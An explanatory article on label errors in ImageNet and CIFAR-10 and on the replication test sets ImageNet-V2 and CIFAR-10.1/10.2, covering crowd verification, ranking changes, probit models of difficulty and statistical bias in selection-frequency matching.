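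Confident learning assumes that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on the true class. A leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a distant or blurred leopard is also more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than a clear one, so the estimated number of errors is only approximate. The labels that confident learning flags aren't necessarily wrong either. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 ImageNet images of missiles were labeled "projectile", even though a missile is a kind of projectile.

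### The crowd check

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had five Mechanical Turk workers look at each image with a flagged label, next to clear examples of the recorded class and of the class that the classifier preferred. Each worker said whether the image showed the recorded class, the other class, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded class alone, the team counted the label as an error. On average across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the flagged labels as errors.

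| | ImageNet validation set | CIFAR-10 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 5,440 | 275 |
| Confirmed as errors | 2,916 | 54 |
| Confirmed errors, share of all images | 5.83% | 0.54% |
| Majority chose the classifier's label | 1,428 | 18 |
| Majority chose both labels | 597 | 0 |
| Majority chose neither label | 293 | 4 |
| No majority | 598 | 32 |

These error rates leave out wrong labels that the method failed to flag. To estimate how many it missed, the three authors and an experienced labeller reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. They found label problems in 16 percent of the unflagged images, which raises the estimated error rate for the whole validation set to about 20 percent.

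That figure includes images for which both labels are correct. Counting only the images whose recorded label the reviewers rejected gives about 9 percent, which is closer to the 12 percent in ReImageNet.

### What happened to the rankings

Removing or correcting the wrong labels left the rankings of 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models essentially unchanged. Rankings also stayed largely the same on new test images that Recht and colleagues collected.

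The order changed drastically when the team ranked the models only on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet-large, the most accurate of the 34 models overall, matched the wrong recorded label on 19.6 percent of these images, more than any other model. With the corrected labels it scored 66.3 percent and fell to 29th place. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, came last on the recorded labels with 6.5 percent and first on the corrected ones with 82.4 percent. Not every small model did well. AlexNet, the least accurate model overall, also came last on the corrected labels.

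These mislabeled images are too few to affect the full ranking. Northcutt's *Benchmarking Keras and PyTorch Pre-Trained Models* (2019) lists top-1 accuracies of 80.83 percent for NASNet-large and 68.37 percent for ResNet-18. NASNet-large repeats more of the wrong labels than ResNet-18 does, but this accounts for only about 0.4 points of its 12.5-point lead.

The team then calculated how common wrong labels would have to be for the ranking of the whole test set to change. They simulated removing correctly labelled images at random, so that the originally mislabelled ones made up a larger share, and scored the models against the corrected labels. At a share $N$ of originally mislabelled images, a model's expected accuracy is

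$$A(N) = N A_{\text{mislabelled}} + (1-N) A_{\text{other}}.$$

On ImageNet, $N$ is 2.9 percent after images without an agreed label are removed. ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when $N$ reaches 9 percent, a rise of about 6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, $N$ starts at 0.2 percent, and the smaller VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19 after a rise of about 5 points. The often-quoted 6 and 5 percent refer to these hypothetical increases, and neither reversal occurs on the datasets as they stand.

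The ImageNet figure also depends on which ResNet-50 one uses. The software libraries PyTorch and Keras each distribute their own trained copy, with top-1 accuracies of 75.06 and 70.35 percent in Northcutt's list. Combined with the models' accuracies on the mislabelled images, these figures imply that PyTorch's ResNet-18 overtakes the Keras ResNet-50 when roughly 10 percent of the test set is mislabelled, but overtakes the PyTorch ResNet-50 only at roughly 43 percent. The published 9 percent therefore seems to describe the Keras copy.

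The CIFAR-10 result is based on the 18 images with an agreed replacement label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller report in their appendix that VGG-11 classified 66.7 percent of them correctly (12 images) and VGG-19 classified 38.9 percent correctly (7 images).

The way the team selected images may also have exaggerated the reversal on ImageNet. An image could enter the group of 1,428 only if a ResNet-50's predictions disagreed with its recorded label, and the corrected label was always the class that this network predicted instead. A model that makes similar predictions would score low on the recorded labels and high on the corrected ones. The top two models on the corrected labels were both ResNets.

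*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured the effect of wrong labels on ImageNet-Hard, a real test set that has many of them. It used ReImageNet to correct the labels of the images that came from the validation set, leaving out those that show no ImageNet class. About a fifth of the remaining images had a wrong label, but correcting them changed the ranking of 103 models only slightly. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93, so about 3.5 percent of all pairs of models changed order. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The best model's accuracy rose by only one point, because it gained credit for 26 percent of the answers previously marked wrong but lost it for 13 percent of those previously marked right.

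### Whether a second crowd would agree

Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, object that the crowd votes behind the corrections may not be reproducible. They repeated the check for nine of the ten datasets, again with five workers per item, and compared the two majority votes on whether the recorded label was right. Their measure, Krippendorff's $\alpha$, subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

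$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{observed agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

In three of the nine experiments, all on text datasets (newsgroup posts, Amazon reviews and film reviews), reliability was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the first vote was almost no help in predicting the second. The two votes agreed on 71.8 percent of the flagged ImageNet images, against 50.2 percent expected by chance, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.435. For CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ was 0.384. Both values are below 0.6, a commonly recommended minimum.

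The objection is most serious for CIFAR-10. The two votes disagreed on 17.5 percent of its flagged images, and changing a few votes on the 18 relabelled images could remove VGG-11's advantage. The ImageNet result is more reliable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller repeated their ranking on the 468 images for which all five workers had chosen the same replacement, and the models that did best on the recorded labels still tended to do worst on the corrected ones. But workers who all agree can still be wrong. For one image labelled "tick", the crowd accepted "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider.

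Wong and colleagues may also have underestimated the reliability of the ImageNet votes. Their workers did not see the example photographs that had helped the original workers, and agreement between individual workers on ImageNet fell from 0.474 to 0.224. In a small trial with 100 items per dataset, more experienced workers raised the reliability of the majority vote from 0.074 to 0.644 for Amazon reviews, but only from 0.435 to 0.444 for ImageNet, so careless workers are unlikely to be the main problem on ImageNet. The flagged images may be hard for anyone without specialist knowledge.

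### Rankings on 625 relabelled classes

The relabelling of 625 classes that Kisel and colleagues published in March 2026 changed some rankings on the dataset as it stands. Of 13 models, the top two and bottom six kept their places, but the five in between changed order.

| Model | Recorded labels (%) | Place | New labels (%) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.28 | 3 | 86.53 | 5 |
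| DINOv3 | 84.18 | 4 | 85.61 | 7 |
| SigLIP2-g | 84.14 | 5 | 87.12 | 3 |
| SigLIP2 | 83.30 | 6 | 86.83 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 82.40 | 7 | 86.45 | 6 |

The three models that rose, unlike the two that fell, do not use ImageNet's training labels. This probably explains why Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller saw no such change, since all their models had trained on the same labels and learned many of the same mistakes. The five models rank in the same new order under the full ReImageNet labels.

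EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2-g switch places much as in the worked example. EfficientNetV2 leads by 1.1 points on the recorded labels, but SigLIP2-g leads on the new ones. On the 16,177 images where the recorded label is also the only new label, they are nearly tied, with EfficientNetV2 at 92.67 percent and SigLIP2-g at 92.55 percent. SigLIP2-g's lead on the new labels comes almost entirely from the 2,972 images where the annotators rejected the recorded label and found another. EfficientNetV2 leads on the recorded labels partly because it matches more of the rejected ones.

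The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02, the top model, shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points, although GPT-4o stayed in ninth place. A small part of the drop comes from images with no valid class, where any prediction counts as correct. Without them, the gap would be 8.0 points. On the 1,894 single-label images whose recorded label was wrong, the order nearly reversed, with four multimodal language models in the top places and EVA-02 in twelfth.

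The labels for these images are themselves uncertain. When the annotators reviewed the images on which they and GPT-4o disagreed, they adopted its answer or added it to their own for 52.6 percent of the single-label images and 49.5 percent of the multi-label ones. They kept at least part of their own answer and added nothing from GPT-4o for 30.9 and 47.5 percent, respectively, and made other changes to the rest.

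The annotators did not know which answer came from GPT-4o, so they were not simply deferring to it. They abandoned their first answer entirely on 50.6 percent of the disputed single-label images, or about 500 of the 1,894. The rankings above use the labels from before this review, so the near-reversal on these images is much less certain than the order of the models on the full set.

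## The new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade and keeping the designs and settings that scored best. Some of the progress might have applied only to those images, and correcting their labels would not show how models perform on new ones. Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new test sets with the original procedures and scoring existing models on them.

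### Collecting CIFAR-10.1

The new CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the source of the original CIFAR-10 images. The team first found the exact copy of every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images and noted its search term. They kept the 25 most common terms per class, which together account for more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10. The mix of terms matters because a class can lean heavily toward some of them. The most common term for "airplane" is "stealth bomber", so a new set with mostly civilian aircraft would have been a different test.

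One author did the students' job, looking through the CIFAR-10 images for each search term and then picking similar ones, for a total of about 9,000 candidates. A second author removed any that were unclear or broke the original instructions. The team then drew a random sample with the same proportions of search terms as CIFAR-10 and removed near-duplicates. They did not run any classifier on the images until the set was complete, so existing models could not influence which images they chose.

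The new CIFAR-10 test set was kept small in case the creators of CIFAR-10 had already taken the best pictures. This seems to have left enough good pictures to choose from, since "alley cat" was the only term for which the first author had to examine every remaining image.

### Collecting ImageNet-V2

For ImageNet, the team replicated the validation set. Nearly all its images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whereas the training images came from several search engines. The team searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms of each class and accepted photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013. This window starts the day after the last public release of the competition data. An earlier window would have matched the original period, but the best photographs from that period might already have been in ImageNet.

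When a class had too few usable images, the team extended the window by a year or tried other search terms, including translations. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

Mechanical Turk workers then did the same task as for the original ImageNet. They saw a grid of 48 photographs and ticked every one that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each grid, and an image's selection frequency is the share of them who ticked it. A low value can reflect a poor picture or a confusing class. For example, workers often thought that "nail", the fastener, meant fingernails, and did not tick correct images.

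As a quality check, each grid included at least six images from the original validation set, three from the same class and three from a similar one. The team also used these images to measure how often the new workers selected the old images. They needed this measurement because ImageNet's creators had not published the level of agreement they required for each class, and workers hired years later might judge differently anyway.

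The team divided each class's original validation images into five bands of selection frequency, from 0–0.2 to 0.8–1, and chose ten new images for the class in the same proportions. When a band had too few candidates, the team used the next higher band, which affected 0.8 percent of the images. The resulting version, MatchedFrequency, has an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation set.

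Finally, the team compared every new image with original images from its class and replaced any that were wrong, blurred or clearly different. At one point, about half of the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, so they replaced some of them with photos of live sharks. The review took 33 rounds and raised a ResNet's accuracy by about four points, so it cannot have caused the later drop in accuracy.

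### How far accuracy fell

All 34 CIFAR-10 models and all 67 ImageNet models scored lower on the new images. The table shows top-1 accuracy for some of these models. Random features and Fisher vectors are methods from before deep networks became standard.

| Dataset | Model | Original test set (%) | New test set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
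| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features (smallest version) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 71.0 | 57.4 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
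| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (largest version) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues report drops of 11 to 14 points for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers at the time. The three Fisher vector models lost 6.2 to 11.0 points, but they started from lower accuracy. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, close to the 89 percent of the best competition entry in 2013.

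A straight line describes the results for each dataset well. With accuracies in percent, the lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7, \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2.$$

For ResNet-110, the CIFAR-10 line gives $1.69 \times 93.5 - 72.7 = 85.3$ percent, close to the measured 85.2. The ImageNet line is fitted only to the convolutional networks and gives 18.8 percent for the Fisher vector model in the table, well below its actual 24.1. Both slopes are above 1, so an extra point of accuracy on the old test set goes with more than a point on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed, with no model moving more than four places on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet.

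The team also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method to resist adversarial perturbations. It fell almost exactly on the same line, so its resistance to small pixel changes gave it no advantage on new photographs.

### Three possible sources of the drop

As before, $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the old and new distributions and $L$ is a model's error rate. If $S$ is the old test set and $S'$ the new one, the difference between the two test errors has three parts:

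$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}.$$

For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the left side is $21.7 - 33.0 = -11.3$ points. It is negative because the error rate rose.

The generalization gap comes from the random choice of new test images. Nobody had tuned the models on these images, so ordinary sampling statistics apply. With 10,000 images, the measured accuracy is within about one point of the true value at 95 percent confidence, and within about two points at 99.99 percent. Sampling error therefore cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

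The adaptivity gap is how much tuning on the old test set has lowered a model's error on it, compared with fresh images from the same distribution. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images or their labels. A single model's results cannot separate the two gaps. ResNet-152's drop in accuracy might be ten points of overfitting and one of distribution shift, or the reverse.

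### Whether the models had overfitted

Recht and colleagues tried to separate the two gaps by comparing many models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one (a slope above 1), and the rankings were stable, which suggests that progress was not mostly overfitting. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have overfitted more. If that explained most of their progress, a gain of five points on the old test set might bring only two on the new one, for a slope of 0.4, and heavily tuned models would fall behind less tuned ones.

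The slope and the ranking do not rule out overfitting that affects every model equally, because neither would change if tuning had raised every old score by four points. A direct test would need images that the original creators had collected at the same time as the originals and kept hidden, and the team knew of none.

Cross-validation provides some indirect evidence. For CIFAR-10, the team added the old test images to the training set and held out a fifth of the original training images for testing, doing this five times with a different fifth each time. A VGG network scored between 93.5 and 94.0 percent on the held-out images, compared with 93.6 percent on the old test set and 84.9 percent on CIFAR-10.1. If past tuning had favoured the old test images, the network should have done worse on the held-out ones. A similar experiment on ImageNet also found no drop. A large constant effect therefore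 seems unlikely, although the held-out images were not entirely fresh, because researchers also tune models to fit the training images.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, concludes from the replication that the best strategy for doing well on the new test set was apparently to keep improving on the old one. It is less clear why years of reusing the old test set did so little harm. Researchers may learn too little from each test score to exploit the quirks of particular images, or the models they try may be too similar for choosing among them to cause much overfitting. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

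They also tested several other explanations for the drop on CIFAR-10:

- **Near-duplicates.** About 8 percent of the old test images closely resemble a training image, which makes them easy. Suppose a model scores 93 percent overall and 100 percent on these. Its accuracy $a$ on the rest satisfies $0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08$, so $a$ is 92.4 percent. This accounts for only 0.6 points of a drop of about 8.
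- **Poorly chosen settings.** Retuning a VGG network for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3 to 85.8 percent.
- **A visible difference between the sets.** The team trained networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best was right 53.1 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

They also added half of the new images to the training set and tested on the other half. In two trials, accuracy rose only from 84.9 percent to 85.1 and 85.4 percent. The team's first report, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), treats this as evidence against a large distribution shift. The 2019 paper adds that the model may have been unable to learn the difference between the old and new images. This caution is reasonable, because the new images made up only about 2 percent of the enlarged training set.

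Nine graduate students also labelled the images that the models found hardest, roughly 5 percent of each set. On average, they agreed with the recorded label on 77.2 percent of the old images and 78.0 percent of the new ones, so the new images were no harder for people. But the sample had only 115 new images, which leaves each student's score uncertain by about eight points either way, and the students did not label the other 95 percent of the set. They disagreed with the recorded label on an average of more than a fifth of the hardest images in both sets. The researchers inspected the new images that every model got wrong and judged all their labels correct. They already knew those labels, whereas the students had to name a 32-by-32-pixel picture without help.

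### Three versions of ImageNet-V2

The team built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates. For Threshold0.7, they chose ten images per class at random from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten images per class with the highest selection frequencies. They removed wrong labels from both by hand, as they had for MatchedFrequency.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) | ResNet-50 top-1 (%) | PNASNet-large top-1 (%) |
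|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | – | 76.1 | 82.9 |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 63.3 | 72.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 72.7 | 80.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | 78.1 | 83.9 |

Average top-1 accuracy differs by 13.9 points between MatchedFrequency and TopImages, even though both contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website and period. The choice of photographs thus affected the scores as much as several years of model development, since VGG-11, a network from 2014, and PNASNet-large, the best model in the study, are also 13.9 points apart on the original validation set.

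A drop between two test sets is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people selected the images. If Recht and colleagues had published only TopImages, readers might have concluded that ImageNet models do slightly better on new photographs. The team also estimates that it could have built a set on which models were even less accurate, using correctly labeled images that, on average, more than half of the workers had selected.

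An image may also have several correct labels, only one of which is recorded. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) cites a comparison, based on samples of 1,000 images, in which 30.0 percent of the original images and 34.4 percent of the ImageNet-V2 images had several labels. Suppose that a model chooses at random among the valid labels and matches the recorded one 45 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. The extra 4.4 percent of multi-label images would then lower its accuracy by $4.4 \times 0.55 = 2.4$ points, a small part of the 11.8-point drop.

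The drop in accuracy on MatchedFrequency is also odd, because workers selected its images slightly more often than the old ones. Within the same band of selection frequency, models still scored lower on the new images, by 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest bands and about 20 points in the middle ones. Either selection frequency misses something that makes images hard for models, or the measured frequencies are not comparable between the two sets. The second explanation probably accounts for most of the drop, since correcting a statistical bias in the measurements reduced the unexplained part from 11.7 to about 3.6 points, according to Anzaku et al.

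### A model of image difficulty and model skill

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a harder test set could lower every score and still preserve the ranking. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier has a skill $s$. The probability that the classifier gets the image right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(s - \tau),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below $z$. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. If skill is higher by 1, it is 84 percent.

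Suppose that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To find a classifier's accuracy on the whole set, let $Z$ be a standard normal variable that is independent of $\tau$. Then $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that $Z \le s - \tau$, or equivalently that $Z + \tau \le s$. The sum $Z + \tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$, so the accuracy is

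$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides puts the accuracy on what statisticians call the probit scale, where 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For an old test set with parameters $\mu_1, \sigma_1$ and a new one with $\mu_2, \sigma_2$,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_1) = \frac{s-\mu_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\alpha_2) = \frac{s-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

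Solving the first equation for $s$ and substituting it into the second gives a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_2) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_1) + v, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

The skill $s$ has dropped out, so classifiers of every skill level lie on the same line.

For example, let both standard deviations be 1 and let the mean difficulty rise from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy of a classifier with skill 1.5 falls from $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt{2})$, or about 86 percent, to $\Phi(1.0/\sqrt{2})$, or about 76 percent. The accuracy of one with skill 0.5 falls from about 64 percent to exactly 50 percent. The weaker classifier loses about 14 points and the stronger one about 10, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. When accuracy is plotted in percentage points, the line through these two classifiers has a slope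 of about 1.2.

Recht and colleagues describe the slopes above 1 as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy, but in the example neither classifier is more robust. A strong classifier loses fewer points because most images are still well within its ability. Researchers who measure effective robustness therefore compare a model with the trend for other models, rather than looking only at its drop in accuracy.

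On CIFAR-10, most of the difference between models disappears on the probit scale. The smallest random-features model lost 15.4 points and the best network lost 2.9, but their probit drops are 0.50 and 0.45. On ImageNet, the probit drop is 0.24 for the weakest Fisher vector model, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet-large, so it grows slightly with accuracy even though the slope in percentage points is above 1. Difficulty may vary more in the new set, which would make $u$ less than 1, but growing overfitting could produce the same pattern. The ImageNet slope is therefore weaker evidence against overfitting than it appears. Among the networks that came after AlexNet, however, the probit drop barely changes, from 0.35 for VGG-11 to 0.36 for PNASNet-large, so overfitting probably did not increase much over those years.

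Recht and colleagues present the model only as an illustration, and the straight lines may have another cause. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the fact that strong models correctly classify most of the images that weaker models do. They compared 66 of the ImageNet models in pairs. The weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9 percent of images in every pair, and on fewer than 5 percent in about three quarters of the pairs.

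Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 percent on a test set, and each gets right everything the weaker ones do. All three are then right on 60 percent of the images, only the better two on another 10 percent, and only the best on a further 10 percent. A new test set changes the sizes of these groups. If they became 50, 40 and 0 percent, the models would score 50, 90 and 90 percent, and plotting these scores against the old ones would give points far from a straight line. Mania and Sra prove that this cannot happen if the groups change only moderately. If the shift is as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the middle model must stay within 5.5 percentage points of the line through the other two. Real models lie much closer to the line, so the proof explains the trend but not how tight it is.

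Both explanations assume that models largely agree on which images are hard, but they don't depend on why those images are hard. An image may be hard because the object is in an unusual pose, because the recorded label is wrong, or because that label is one of several valid ones.

### Harder or different

Lu, Nott and colleagues released CIFAR 10.2 with their 2020 paper *Harder or Different?* The dataset is a second replication of CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The new images might be harder examples of what CIFAR-10 already contains, or they might differ from it in some other way. Several later studies of both replications are relevant to this question.

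The second replication produced the same linear pattern as the first. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on each new set, including nearest-neighbour methods and random forests. On the probit scale, a straight line relating original to new accuracy explained 99.5 percent of the variation on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.7 percent on CIFAR-10.2. A line fitted to 219 models on ImageNet-V2 explained 99.6 percent. Training a CIFAR-10 model for less time or on fewer images lowered its accuracy on both the original and new sets, but the model stayed on the same line.

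The relationship can be looser when the data change in other ways. Miller and colleagues also trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a different hospital. Models that scored 95 percent on images from the original hospitals scored from about 50 to 95 percent on the new ones. The CIFAR-10 replications look much more like a general increase in difficulty than like this kind of shift.

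Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured difficulty without using the test labels. They trained ten copies of a ResNet-18 from different random starting points and averaged the class probabilities that the copies gave to each image. If $p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

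The entropy is 0 when all copies assign the same class a probability of 1, 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two classes, and 2.3 when it is split evenly among all ten. The image's confusion score is its average entropy over training.

| Test set | Mean confusion score | Accuracy after 100 rounds of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71 |
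| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69 |

The new sets contain fewer images with low confusion scores and more with high ones, and Şimşek and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to this change. Wrong labels in the new sets cannot have caused the change in scores, because the score depends only on the pixels and the trained networks. The most confusing images include greyscale pictures, objects in unusual colours, and planes whose wings and tail are not visible. CIFAR-10 also has such images, but fewer.

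Networks may disagree about an image because it is hard or because it is unlike anything in their training data, and the confusion score does not fully separate the two. The score also does not show whether people would find the image clear. A person might easily recognize a plane without visible wings, or might think it looks just as much like a ship.

Wrong labels may still explain part of the drop. *Deephys* (2023), which compares what individual units in a network respond to, found very similar responses to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. Its example images suggested that CIFAR-10.2 has many more mislabelled and difficult pictures, but it gives no count. The table above weakly supports this, since accuracy is two points lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1 even though the CIFAR-10.2 images are slightly less confusing. But with about 2,000 images in each set, a two-point difference could easily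 be due to chance.

The best model matched 95.5 percent of the recorded labels in CIFAR-10.1, so at most about 4.5 percent of those labels can be mistakes that models cannot predict. Such mistakes could explain all of that model's 2.9-point drop in accuracy, but not all of ResNet-110's 8.3-point drop or the weakest model's 15.4-point drop.

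## How noisy human ratings made ImageNet-V2 harder than intended

Models scored almost 12 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original validation set, even though crowd workers had selected the new images slightly more often than the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to noise in the workers' ratings. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people would select an image, so choosing images by that estimate let in more hard ones than ImageNet-V2's creators intended.

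### Matching images on a rough estimate

Researchers who repeat a drug trial for an age-related disease need patients similar in age to the first group, or they cannot compare the results. Engstrom and colleagues call this statistic matching. Recht and colleagues matched ImageNet-V2 images to ImageNet images on selection frequency, band by band.

Nobody can observe an image's true selection frequency, the share of an unlimited crowd that would tick it. If that share is 0.6, ten workers will give the image eight or more ticks about one time in six, and four or fewer about equally often. These errors cancel out over many ratings of the same image, but not when a team picks images because of their ratings.

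Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. In their example, someone has a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a large pile of fair coins. They flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that, like the trick coins, land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 does this, so a large enough pile will supply plenty of matches. In the next ten flips, though, the chosen fair coins will average five heads. Nobody could discover this from the first ten flips, because the coins were chosen for those results.

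The original ImageNet images had already been filtered once, whereas the new candidates were mostly unfiltered search results from Flickr. Models scored 20.8 points lower on the candidates as a whole than on the original images. A highly rated candidate was therefore more likely than an original image with the same rating to be a mediocre image that its ten workers happened to overrate.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency and $\hat s$ the measured one, and let $i$ stand for either the original images or the candidates. Then

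$$p_i(s \mid \hat s) = \frac{p_i(s)\; p(\hat s \mid s)}{p_i(\hat s)}.$$

The term $p(\hat s \mid s)$ describes the random variation due to which workers happen to rate an image, and it is the same for both collections. The distribution of true frequencies, $p_i(s)$, differs between them, so the same rating implies a lower true frequency for a candidate than for an original image.

The width of the bands could have caused a separate error. In the band from 0 to 0.2, for instance, the original images might cluster around 0.15 and the candidates around 0.1. Engstrom and colleagues think this mattered little, because the measured averages of the two finished sets were close.

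### The bias in a simple model

To calculate the size of the effect, Engstrom and colleagues model the true selection frequencies with beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. They use $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ for the candidates and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for the original images. The mean of $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ is $a/(a+b)$, so with $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the mean selection frequency is 0.5 for the candidates and 0.6 for the original images.

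Suppose seven of ten workers tick an image. Bayes' rule then gives an expected true frequency of $(7+2)/(10+4) = 0.643$ if the image is a candidate and $(7+3)/(10+5) = 0.667$ if it is an original.

In this model, the team accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight, which is how common its rating is among the original images divided by how common it is among the candidates. An image with $k$ ticks from ten workers has a weight of $(k+2)/7$. An image with true frequency $s$ gets $10s$ ticks on average, so its average weight is $(10s+2)/7$. If the ratings were perfect, its weight would be $2s$. A hard image with $s = 0.1$ therefore gets an average weight of 0.43 instead of 0.20, which makes it more than twice as likely to enter the new set as it should be. An easy image with $s = 0.9$ gets 1.57 instead of 1.80.

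For $n$ workers, the true selection frequencies in the new set follow the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

The first part is the distribution that the team wanted and the second is the unfiltered candidate pool. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the mixture looks like this:

| Workers per image | Share of the target distribution (%) | Share of the candidate pool (%) | Mean true selection frequency (target 0.600) |
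|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 44 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 71 | 29 | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91 | 9 | 0.591 |
| 400 | 99 | 1 | 0.599 |

In every row, the ratings the team used for selection would still average 0.600, so the match would look perfect. Adding workers reduces the bias only slowly. Getting the candidate pool's share down to 1 percent would take about 400 workers per image, or roughly 83 million ratings for the 208,145 candidates.

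The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are only illustrative. The model shows the direction of the bias and how it shrinks with more workers, but the size of the bias in ImageNet-V2 has to be estimated from data.

### New ratings from 40 workers per image

Engstrom and colleagues had new workers rate all of ImageNet-V2 and a subset of the original validation images. The pictures appeared in grids of 48, each containing ten original images of a class, ten from ImageNet-V2, 22 other Flickr images and six controls from other classes. Forty workers saw each grid, without knowing where each picture came from.

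| | Original images (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average selection frequency, Recht and colleagues | 71 | 73 | +2 |
| Average selection frequency, Engstrom and colleagues | 85.2 | 80.7 | −4.5 |

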